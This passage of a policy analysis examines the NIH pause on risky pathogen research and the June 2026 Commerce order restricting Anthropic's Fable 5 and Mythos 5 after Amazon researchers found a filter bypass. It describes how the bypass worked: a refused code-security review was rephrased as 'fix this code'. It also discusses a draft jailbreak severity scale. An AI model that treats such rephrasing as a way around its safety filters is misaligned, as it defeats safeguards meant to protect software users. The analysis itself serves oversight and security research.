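The new policy did not restart the suspended projects. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the suspension will end once agencies publish their own guidance and the independent board exists. The board was due in October 2026 and the guidance in mid-November, though another passage of the policy gives agencies until January 2027. *Science* reported in August that 40 projects were still on hold, about half of them on TB, and that NIH had since paused at least several more studies. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* still listed NIH's guidance as pending and the flagged research as paused.

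The definition did damage separate from that of the delay, because it put projects on the list in the first place. If Memoli added nearly a dozen of the 22 or more TB awards, NIAID's own staff had left about half of them on the list. So specialists who were willing to clear some TB studies thought that others fit the definition, or might. A quick final policy with the same seven outcomes would still have sent those studies to a reviewer.

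The lack of a final policy explains why NIH also stopped the studies its staff had cleared, and why all of them stayed stopped for so long. Suppose OSTP had met its September 2025 deadline, agencies had taken 120 days to write guidance, and the board had taken the 90 days the policy allows for a review. A harmless project could have restarted by the end of March 2026. If NIH instead publishes its guidance in December 2026 and the board takes 90 days, the same project will restart in March 2027. On these assumptions, the late policy accounts for about a year of the interruption. A project that the board finds to be dangerous gain-of-function research will not restart with federal money, however quickly the board decides.

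## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

After President Trump's May 2025 order on pathogen research, NIH took about six weeks to announce that it would suspend projects. The Commerce Department moved faster in June 2026, restricting two of Anthropic's AI models about a day after the Treasury secretary heard of a way around one model's safeguards. Officials were already uneasy about the models, partly because Anthropic had been warning about their hacking ability since April.

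### The April warning and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

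Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to large companies such as Amazon Web Services, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had similar models. Anthropic expected attackers to have such models soon and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

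This capability warning came with a narrow remedy. Anthropic limited who could use the model and left everyone else's work alone.

### The 2 June executive order and the launch of Fable 5

On 2 June Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of the models' hacking ability to help decide which ones qualified.

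In May, Trump put off signing a broader version of his executive order on AI cyber threats, reportedly after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he later signed states that its section on new models does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

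Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, on 9 June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted Glasswing partners. Fable 5's automated filters pass risky questions about hacking or biology to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected this to happen in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

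Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped Anthropic look for ways around the filters. Anthropic says none of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It had told customers to expect narrower jailbreaks.

### From Amazon's test to the shutdown

Within days, researchers at Amazon found that Fable 5 would do some code-repair work that its filter was meant to refuse. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI*, a reconstruction for *Fortune* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). That is the usual way to report a flaw, and the matter could have ended with Anthropic adjusting the filter.

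On Thursday 11 June, however, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about something else. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy mentioned the finding and the officials urged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Bessent was leading the government's response to Mythos because hackers might use such a model against banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day, and added that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

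Cai and Haslett (2026) give a different origin in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, a report for Politico. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told them the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* adds that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Nobody has disclosed what those companies said. If they had found problems of their own, officials had more evidence than Amazon's report. But if they were repeating what they had heard about Amazon's finding, the calls would have made it look as if several companies had found problems independently.

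On Friday morning Bessent met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other senior officials to decide what to do. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

The two sides disagree about the next few hours. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of an unexplained "national security threat". Officials also said they had trouble reaching Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A person close to the company replied that officials first asked for Amodei at about noon and were speaking to him within 75 minutes.

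Amodei then took part in three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. He argued that the bypass was narrow and did not carry the risk of a universal jailbreak. Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision, according to a Politico report summarised in *How a warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026). At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. customers everywhere had lost access to both models.

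Officials say they asked Anthropic either to fix the bypass or to withdraw the model. Withdrawal was probably the only way Anthropic could comply that Friday afternoon, because it could hardly retrain and test a filter in ninety minutes. It had a new filter ready by 30 June, 18 days later.

### How the finding changed on the way

Amazon has not published its report. The available descriptions come from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and advised the US delegation in the Wassenaar talks. Anthropic showed her the report and asked for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, she writes that Amazon's researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws.

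Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that Fable 5 identified several of these flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic then gave the same material to other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller, older models.

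| | Amazon's test, as Anthropic and Moussouris describe it | What Sacks and unnamed officials said | What the Commerce letter covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Fable 5, whose filter failed to block some requests | Mythos in one account, Fable 5 in others | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Result | Known and planted flaws, with one demonstration of an exploit | A bypass that could put a cyberweapon into operation | Any use by a foreign national |
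| Other models | Could do the same | Less capable than Mythos, so not a comparable threat | None |

When officials described the finding to the press, they left out the planted flaws and the comparison with other models, the kind of detail that is usually lost from capability warnings. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the first news report of the letter, quotes an official as saying that another company had claimed to jailbreak Mythos, but the filter that failed was Fable 5's. The two are easy to confuse because Fable 5 is Mythos 5 behind a stronger filter, and any gap in that filter gives the user something it was supposed to hold back. The main dispute is over how much the user gets.

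This case differs from the usual pattern in two ways. First, a technical agency, the NSA, checked the report before officials acted, which did not happen with the early studies of chatbots and biological weapons. But the NSA has not published its assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether it tried the same tasks on other models. Second, the restriction was narrower than the warning in one respect, because Jassy had expressed concern about every leading developer and Lutnick restricted only one.

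### The Commerce letter

*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) describes a copy of the letter that Bloomberg obtained. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, in the United States or elsewhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

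The letter was what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Normally, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls a product by adding it to a public list, often after asking for comments. With an "is informed" letter, it privately tells one company that certain transactions now need a licence, and the requirement applies at once. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

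This is a sensible tool when one company is about to ship something dangerous, but it is so fast that nobody outside the government can point out a mistake first. Anthropic had one afternoon of phone calls, whereas BIS received almost 300 comments on the intrusion software rule it proposed in 2015 and started over because of them.

The legal grounds Lutnick cited do not fit the scope of the restriction well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of them, a regulation on military intelligence, covers only users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick's restriction applied to people from every country, and he identified no military-intelligence use that the models made possible. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

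On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick the twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that this law requires, and what it would take to lift the restriction. They also asked whether other public models had the same ability and whether the department had tested them all against one standard.

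### From foreign nationals to everyone

Lutnick did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans, but his letter also covered deemed exports to foreigners inside the United States, so blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to know each user's nationality, and it says it had no reliable way to check this in real time. The restriction took effect immediately, so the company could not build a system for checking first.

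Even a nationality check that was 99.9% accurate would have misjudged 100,000 of every 100 million users, and every foreigner it let through could have put Anthropic in violation of the order. Wired, as quoted in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*, reported that checking nationality would have been hard to do while protecting users' privacy.

The rule also applied to Anthropic's own staff. Rozenshtein observes that a ban on foreign employees might have shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

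Nationality was a poor proxy for the danger. An American criminal could use the bypass as easily as a foreign spy, but the rule as written restricted only foreign nationals, including people who posed no obvious threat, such as a British engineer repairing hospital software. The shutdown also stopped the American criminal, but only because it cut off everyone.

Officials probably expected this result, since they had spent the afternoon asking Anthropic to take both models down. They may have chosen a nationality rule because export law was the quickest way to force a withdrawal that Anthropic had declined. Dutch officials similarly used an export licence in 2012, when they had no other legal means of stopping publication of Fouchier's manuscript.

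### Is using a model an export?

Export law was written for things that move from one person to another, such as machines, files or know-how. A customer who uses Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets an answer. Lawyers disagree about whether anything in that exchange counts as an export, and they have considered the model's weights, its answers and access to the model separately.

Sending the model's weights (its trained parameters) abroad would be an export in the ordinary sense. But Anthropic keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers never receive them. A restriction on the weights alone would have affected some foreign employees and left the public service running.

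A model's answer might also count as an export if it helped a foreigner build controlled software for breaking into computers. Some such software is controlled, and the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled product. This theory would support restricting certain kinds of answers, but Lutnick's letter named the two models as a whole.

The letter restricted access to the models, which is the kind of restriction with the weakest legal support. According to the Harvard essay, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. It has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls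 to foreigners who use controlled technology remotely, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not cover remote use.

The government's best reply is that access to Fable 5 may eventually give away much of what its weights contain, because a foreign laboratory could train its own model on enough of Fable 5's answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has itself complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do it. The Harvard essay responds that the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make an answer a release.

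The comparison is persuasive as a reading of the current rules but less so as a reason to keep them unchanged, because distillation may now be a much more practical way to copy a product than reverse-engineering its object code.

Lawyers differed on the order's legal basis. Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, called the authority plausible on its face, but he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published code as protected speech. On 23 June, Legion Legaltech sued, arguing among other things that the law protects a model's answers as informational material. Commerce lifted the restriction a week later.

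Trump wrote in his executive order that the new framework did not authorise compulsory licensing, but he did not forbid Commerce to require a licence under another law. Still, ten days after he signed it, an American company needed a licence to offer its product. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that this was "a de-facto licensing regime".

### The officials' case

The best evidence for the officials' position concerns Mythos, not Amazon's test. On 11 June, the day Jassy spoke to Bessent, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that, according to the head of the NSA, Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* cites an unnamed official who confirmed that Mythos had found flaws in such systems, a weaker but still alarming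 claim. The NSA declined to comment.

Any official who knew of those tests had good reason to worry that the public could now use the same model with only a filter to restrict it. The official who spoke to Axios for its first report said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This argument is much better than anything in Lutnick's letter because it includes a harm, a reason why a delay would help, and a point at which the restriction would naturally end.

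Acting before the launch would have been better still. According to Axios, a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times about the planned 9 June release and that nobody objected. Anthropic also says it had explicit approval. If unprotected government systems were the reason for the order, officials knew about them before Amazon tested anything.

The day after the order, Sacks gave the fullest public account of the government's position in a post summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the barrier between the consumer model and the hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said officials then imposed the control reluctantly and wanted to lift it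 once Anthropic had fixed the problem. He found it strange that Anthropic called the bypass minor after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*.

In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), other officials complained about Anthropic's attitude and accused the company of failing to "honor" the executive order of 2 June. This accusation is hard to sustain, because the order was voluntary and gave agencies until August to design the framework that Anthropic was supposed to have honoured. More seriously, a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic initially responded that the Amazon report was not a real problem and that the company would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that the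 company had refused to resolve the issue.

The officials' position also has a principle behind it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts two ways of deciding when to control a model. A government can consider what the model adds to what an adversary already has, which is the marginal-risk test from the debate over open-weight models. Or it can act whenever a model has a sensitive ability, whatever other models can do. Hoefer, a government-relations strategist, thinks critics dismiss the second approach too easily, because an ability that has spread cannot be recalled and a government that waits for proof may act too late.

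This argument is weaker for Fable 5 than for an open-weight model, because Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off and did so within five hours of receiving the letter. But an attacker who had already used it to find a flaw in a bank's software would still have known about the flaw. A short suspension while experts examined the report would have been easy to defend on these grounds.

### The case against the order

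Anthropic's argument depends on how its filters work. Because filters make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this extra blocking a safety margin. It made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user who gets past the edge of the filter may reach only the harmless work inside the margin, far from anything that would help an attacker.

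Anthropic said Amazon's bypass gave access to routine defensive work and exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. The company also said that every developer's safeguards have gaps of this kind, so a government that recalled models for them would stop almost all new releases. If Anthropic is right, a filter that blocks a wider margin of routine work could make a model look less safe, because testers would find more ways to get the model to do something the filter was supposed to block.

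Moussouris agreed that the behaviour in the report was ordinary defensive work and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Her opinion matters because she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report, though Anthropic chose her to read it, and because she serves on a technical advisory committee to the Commerce Department. She also wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse at defence.

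Anthropic's new filter blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, so Sacks was right that the company could repair the bypass. But the filter also blocks more harmless requests during everyday programming, as Moussouris predicted.

On 14 June, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that more than 40 people had signed by that evening, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. Two days later, there were almost 150 signatories. They argued that the order took good tools away from defenders while attackers kept theirs. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quotes their view that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

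The signatories knew a lot about computer security but little about Amazon's report, which Moussouris acknowledged her colleagues had not read. Their letter is good evidence that defenders rely on AI for this kind of work and that other models can do it, but weaker evidence about what Amazon found.

The phrase "not uniquely good" also goes further than Anthropic does, since the company says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. Stamos drew a more careful distinction in the Axios interview. He said Fable 5 could show that a flaw was real, but only the Mythos models could turn such a demonstration into a complete attack without human help. He also said that no one could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel and ask for all its security flaws, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise.

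The public evidence favors the critics on Fable 5. Anthropic named the models that reproduced Amazon's results, so the government could check the claim, and no official has publicly shown it to be wrong. The case is less clear for Mythos 5, which was more dangerous than its competitors. But Mythos 5 had no public users, and a gap in Fable 5's filter did not justify taking Mythos 5 away from the defenders Anthropic had vetted.

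### Other reasons for the order

The bypass explains only when officials acted, while a quarrel over Project Glasswing explains why they included Mythos 5 and wrote the rule about foreigners.

In early June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to the programme, many of them abroad. According to a Washington Post report relayed by Herrera and Nolan, the administration had approved a list of 111 and then learned that about 50 more had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Wired identified it as SK Telecom, according to *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* in Tom's Hardware. The company said there was no basis for linking it with China. Anthropic withdrew the company's access when the government asked.

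The White House told Axios that it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this episode, a couple of weeks before the order. A source close to Anthropic said the company had acted without any such threat. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cautions that the Post belongs to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman. An account in which Anthropic had already lost the government's trust makes Jassy's call look less important. But a person close to the administration also told Wired, which Bezos does not own, that a series of events had convinced the White House it could not rely on Anthropic to protect its most advanced technology.

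Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one person for a much less certain claim, that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this in the talks about the bypass. That person may have been describing the SK Telecom episode.

If these reports are right, the order is a good example of what Kingdon described, a solution that was ready before the problem that triggered it. Some officials already wanted export controls because of who had access to Mythos, and Amazon's report gave them an urgent reason to act. Export controls fitted the earlier problem better, since a licence requirement for foreign users of Mythos 5 would have dealt with the disputed list directly and left Fable 5 available.

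Many commentators thought, more simply, that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. The company had refused contract terms allowing the military to use its models for "any lawful purpose", because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that events had proved him right to expel the company.

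Hegseth welcomed the order, but that doesn't show he caused it. The officials who made the decision had been repairing relations with Anthropic. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reported in April that both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon dispute separate and that the Treasury was interested in using Mythos. Officials who just wanted to hurt the company would probably not have approved 111 new users for its most powerful model. The dispute may still have contributed indirectly, by making officials quicker to see Amodei's technical objections as arrogance.

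Some critics blamed Anthropic's own publicity. In one of the first reactions to the order, cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The criticism has some merit. Anthropic had said Mythos was too dangerous to release, then released the same model behind a filter and asked officials to stay calm when someone found a gap in the filter. Days before the order, Amodei had also argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside testing showed unacceptable risks. He wanted safeguards against arbitrary decisions as well, but the order came in a letter that gave no reasons and so did not provide them.

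The April warning seems to have been accurate. Mythos Preview had found flaws that human experts had missed for decades, and the government's own tests apparently gave similar results. If Anthropic had played this down to avoid alarming officials, the companies in Project Glasswing would have had less reason to make repairs quickly.

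## What the June 2026 order cost and what replaced it

The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models in two steps, starting with Mythos 5, the more powerful model. On 26 June, two weeks after his first letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote again to allow "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the terms, which covered a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had the stronger safeguards.

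*Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier in June. The list therefore probably restored access for only about half of them. The sequence makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the models, because they could vet 100 organisations but not Fable 5's customers.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Although the licence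 requirement had ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for its other partners, including foreign ones.

Anthropic also published four commitments. It would give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with staff to help them. It would also tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, contribute computing power and staff to joint research, and work with other developers on a voluntary standard. Amazon's researchers had found a gap in one filter, but the dispute ended with commitments that covered future models. Some of these commitments continued almost two years of earlier cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much the order added.

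### The retest and the government's testers

In Anthropic's retest, weaker models matched what Fable 5 had done for Amazon, which is good evidence that the reported results gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic ran the retest itself and had much to gain from the outcome. The retest also covered only the tasks in the report, so it does not show what the same technique would have produced on harder code, where Fable 5 might have outperformed the weaker models.

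Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". We cannot tell from this second-hand account whether CAISI repeated the comparison with other models.

Even so, praise for the old safeguards is awkward for the department. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of other parts of the department and named CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Strong safeguards can still have a gap, so praising them is compatible with having restricted the models. But if CAISI advised the restrictions in June, the department has not explained what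 changed its testers' minds, or whether they ever thought the gap was serious.

### Evidence of harm and of harm prevented

The claim that the order hurt defenders is mostly assertion. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, judged that the restrictions "likely hurt defenders more than attackers", arguing that sophisticated attackers had already learned to combine several models, while many defenders relied on one supervised model and would find it harder to build a replacement. Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who had read Amazon's report, made a similar argument. Both know the work well, so their opinions are worth having, but neither gave a count of repairs that came late or attacks that succeeded because the models were off.

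The critics' claim that other models could do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's test also weakens their case, because if that is true, defenders could have switched to those models and lost little on such tasks. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. Losing Mythos 5 was probably worse. An earlier version had found thousands of serious flaws within weeks, so a gap of two weeks or more could have delayed many repairs, unless partners could use that version instead.

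The most specific complaint came from a company outside cybersecurity. Legion LegalTech, based in San Jose, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. In its lawsuit, the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). The disruption to its developers was real, but a company seeking an injunction has good reason to describe its losses in the strongest terms.

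There is equally little evidence that the order prevented harm. Kessler spoke of risks, but S&P Global's account of the hearing mentions no attack that the order stopped. Prevented attacks often leave no trace, so this omission proves little. In June an official argued for keeping the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems. If agencies used the 18 days to do that, the order may have done some good that outsiders cannot see. The government could support this argument by disclosing how many flaws it fixed in that time, without naming the systems.

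### The new filter

The new filter stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests the filter diverts to the weaker Opus 4.8.

Even a small increase in wrongly flagged requests matters. Suppose programmers send a million requests, 100 of which use Amazon's technique, and the new filter wrongly flags an extra 0.5% of the rest. It would stop about 99 uses of the technique and divert about 5,000 ordinary requests, or roughly 50 for each use it stops. Each diversion may only give the programmer a slightly worse answer, but anyone whose attempt fails can get the same help from another model.

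The filter also fits poorly with Anthropic's own account of what is dangerous. In a post published after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other models can already find.
- Benign uses, such as debugging and repairing known flaws.

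Amazon's researchers first asked Fable 5 to review code for security problems, and it refused. According to Luta Security, Moussouris's company, they then asked it to "fix this code" and turned the output into test scripts through several manual steps. Most of this work belongs in the last two groups. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify because Anthropic treats developing exploits as high-risk, even though every model it tried could produce this exploit. Anthropic therefore trained a filter to block behaviour that it had mostly described as routine defence.

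In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that the burden falls on organisations that will never qualify for Mythos 5, and that every US developer is now under pressure to adopt oversensitive filters to avoid an order of its own. The first point follows from Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos. The second is plausible, but she offers no measurements from other companies.

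The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic also updated its privacy policy during the dispute to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to help it comply. That data might let the company obey a similar order without cutting off Americans, but it would have to hold sensitive information about its customers in case one came.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In June, Anthropic and officials argued about whether the bypass was serious, without an agreed way to decide. Anthropic has since published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are only informative, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

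Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including other models.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets and types of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

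The scores add up to a provisional level, but if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, or if nobody could fix it soon.

Capability gain means the same as uplift, and it depends on what other tools can already do. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

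The table uses the draft to score Amazon's finding and an invented case in which a prompt on a public forum makes a model write working attacks on unknown flaws in every major operating system. Both scores are illustrations, not Anthropic's ratings.

| Criterion | Amazon's finding | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because other models produced the same results | 4, because it greatly speeds up expert attackers |
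| Breadth | Limited, though it worked on several flaws | Full score |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low, because it took several manual steps | Full score, because one prompt is enough |
| Discoverability | Low while the report was private, higher once Moussouris had described the prompt | Full score |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

An official could dispute the first zero by arguing that the technique might have found new flaws in harder code. If reviewers agreed and gave it a 1, the other three criteria would start to count. The result depends heavily on which tasks and rival models the reviewers choose for the comparison.

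Adding the scores can also give the same total to jailbreaks that pose very different dangers. Suppose every criterion runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A jailbreak that gives a little help with a few attacks but is easy to find and use might score 1, 1, 4 and 4. One that gives experts powerful help with many attacks but is secret and difficult to use might score 4, 4, 1 and 1. Both total 10, although the second could do far more damage if a foreign intelligence service used it. Reviewers could distinguish them only by using their power to raise the level.

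### Who decides the score

Anthropic's draft does not specify who will do the scoring. Developers have an interest in low scores, since a high score could worry customers, lead to another order or force them to weaken a product. The rule against lowering a level offers some protection, but not at the first step, where a developer could choose generous comparisons and stop at zero. In June, the company whose model was under suspicion also ran the retest.

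Others have reasons to prefer high scores. A researcher may want recognition for a serious discovery, and a competitor may benefit from a rival's bad news. CAISI has the expertise to score jailbreaks independently, but it belongs to the department that issued the June order. Whoever does the scoring, publishing the comparison models and the results would let outsiders check the most important number, even if the prompt had to stay secret.

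Anthropic has opened a programme for researchers to report possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). It has promised to start work on protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class. But the severity scale doesn't bind the government, so Lutnick could reimpose the controls even over a finding that scored zero.

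### The lawsuit and the rules on model access

Legion's lawsuit of 23 June also argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). This left unanswered the main question of whether using a model over the internet can count as an export. The Dutch lawsuit over Fouchier's manuscript ended in much the same way.

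Anthropic did not sue over the order. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies in this position consider whether cooperation would bring faster results than litigation. That is sensible advice for any single company, but if they all follow it, judges may never decide how far the government's power extends.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the government's legal position novel and cites three BIS advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014 against treating remote access as an export. The law firm suggests that BIS instead identify the technical features that worry it and publish a narrower control based on them. Every developer would then know in advance which models needed a licence.

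At the July hearing, Kessler said the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, which answered one of the questions four House members had sent to Lutnick. He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the process in the 2 June executive order. The process is formally voluntary, but a company that declines to take part now has good reason to expect a letter.

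On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to partners approved by the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the Anthropic dispute as part of a shift towards "ad hoc government control".

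In November BIS issued a general rule on remote access, but it covers chips rather than models. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, with public comments open until January. It also abolished an export-control category for AI model weights, which the administration had not been enforcing.

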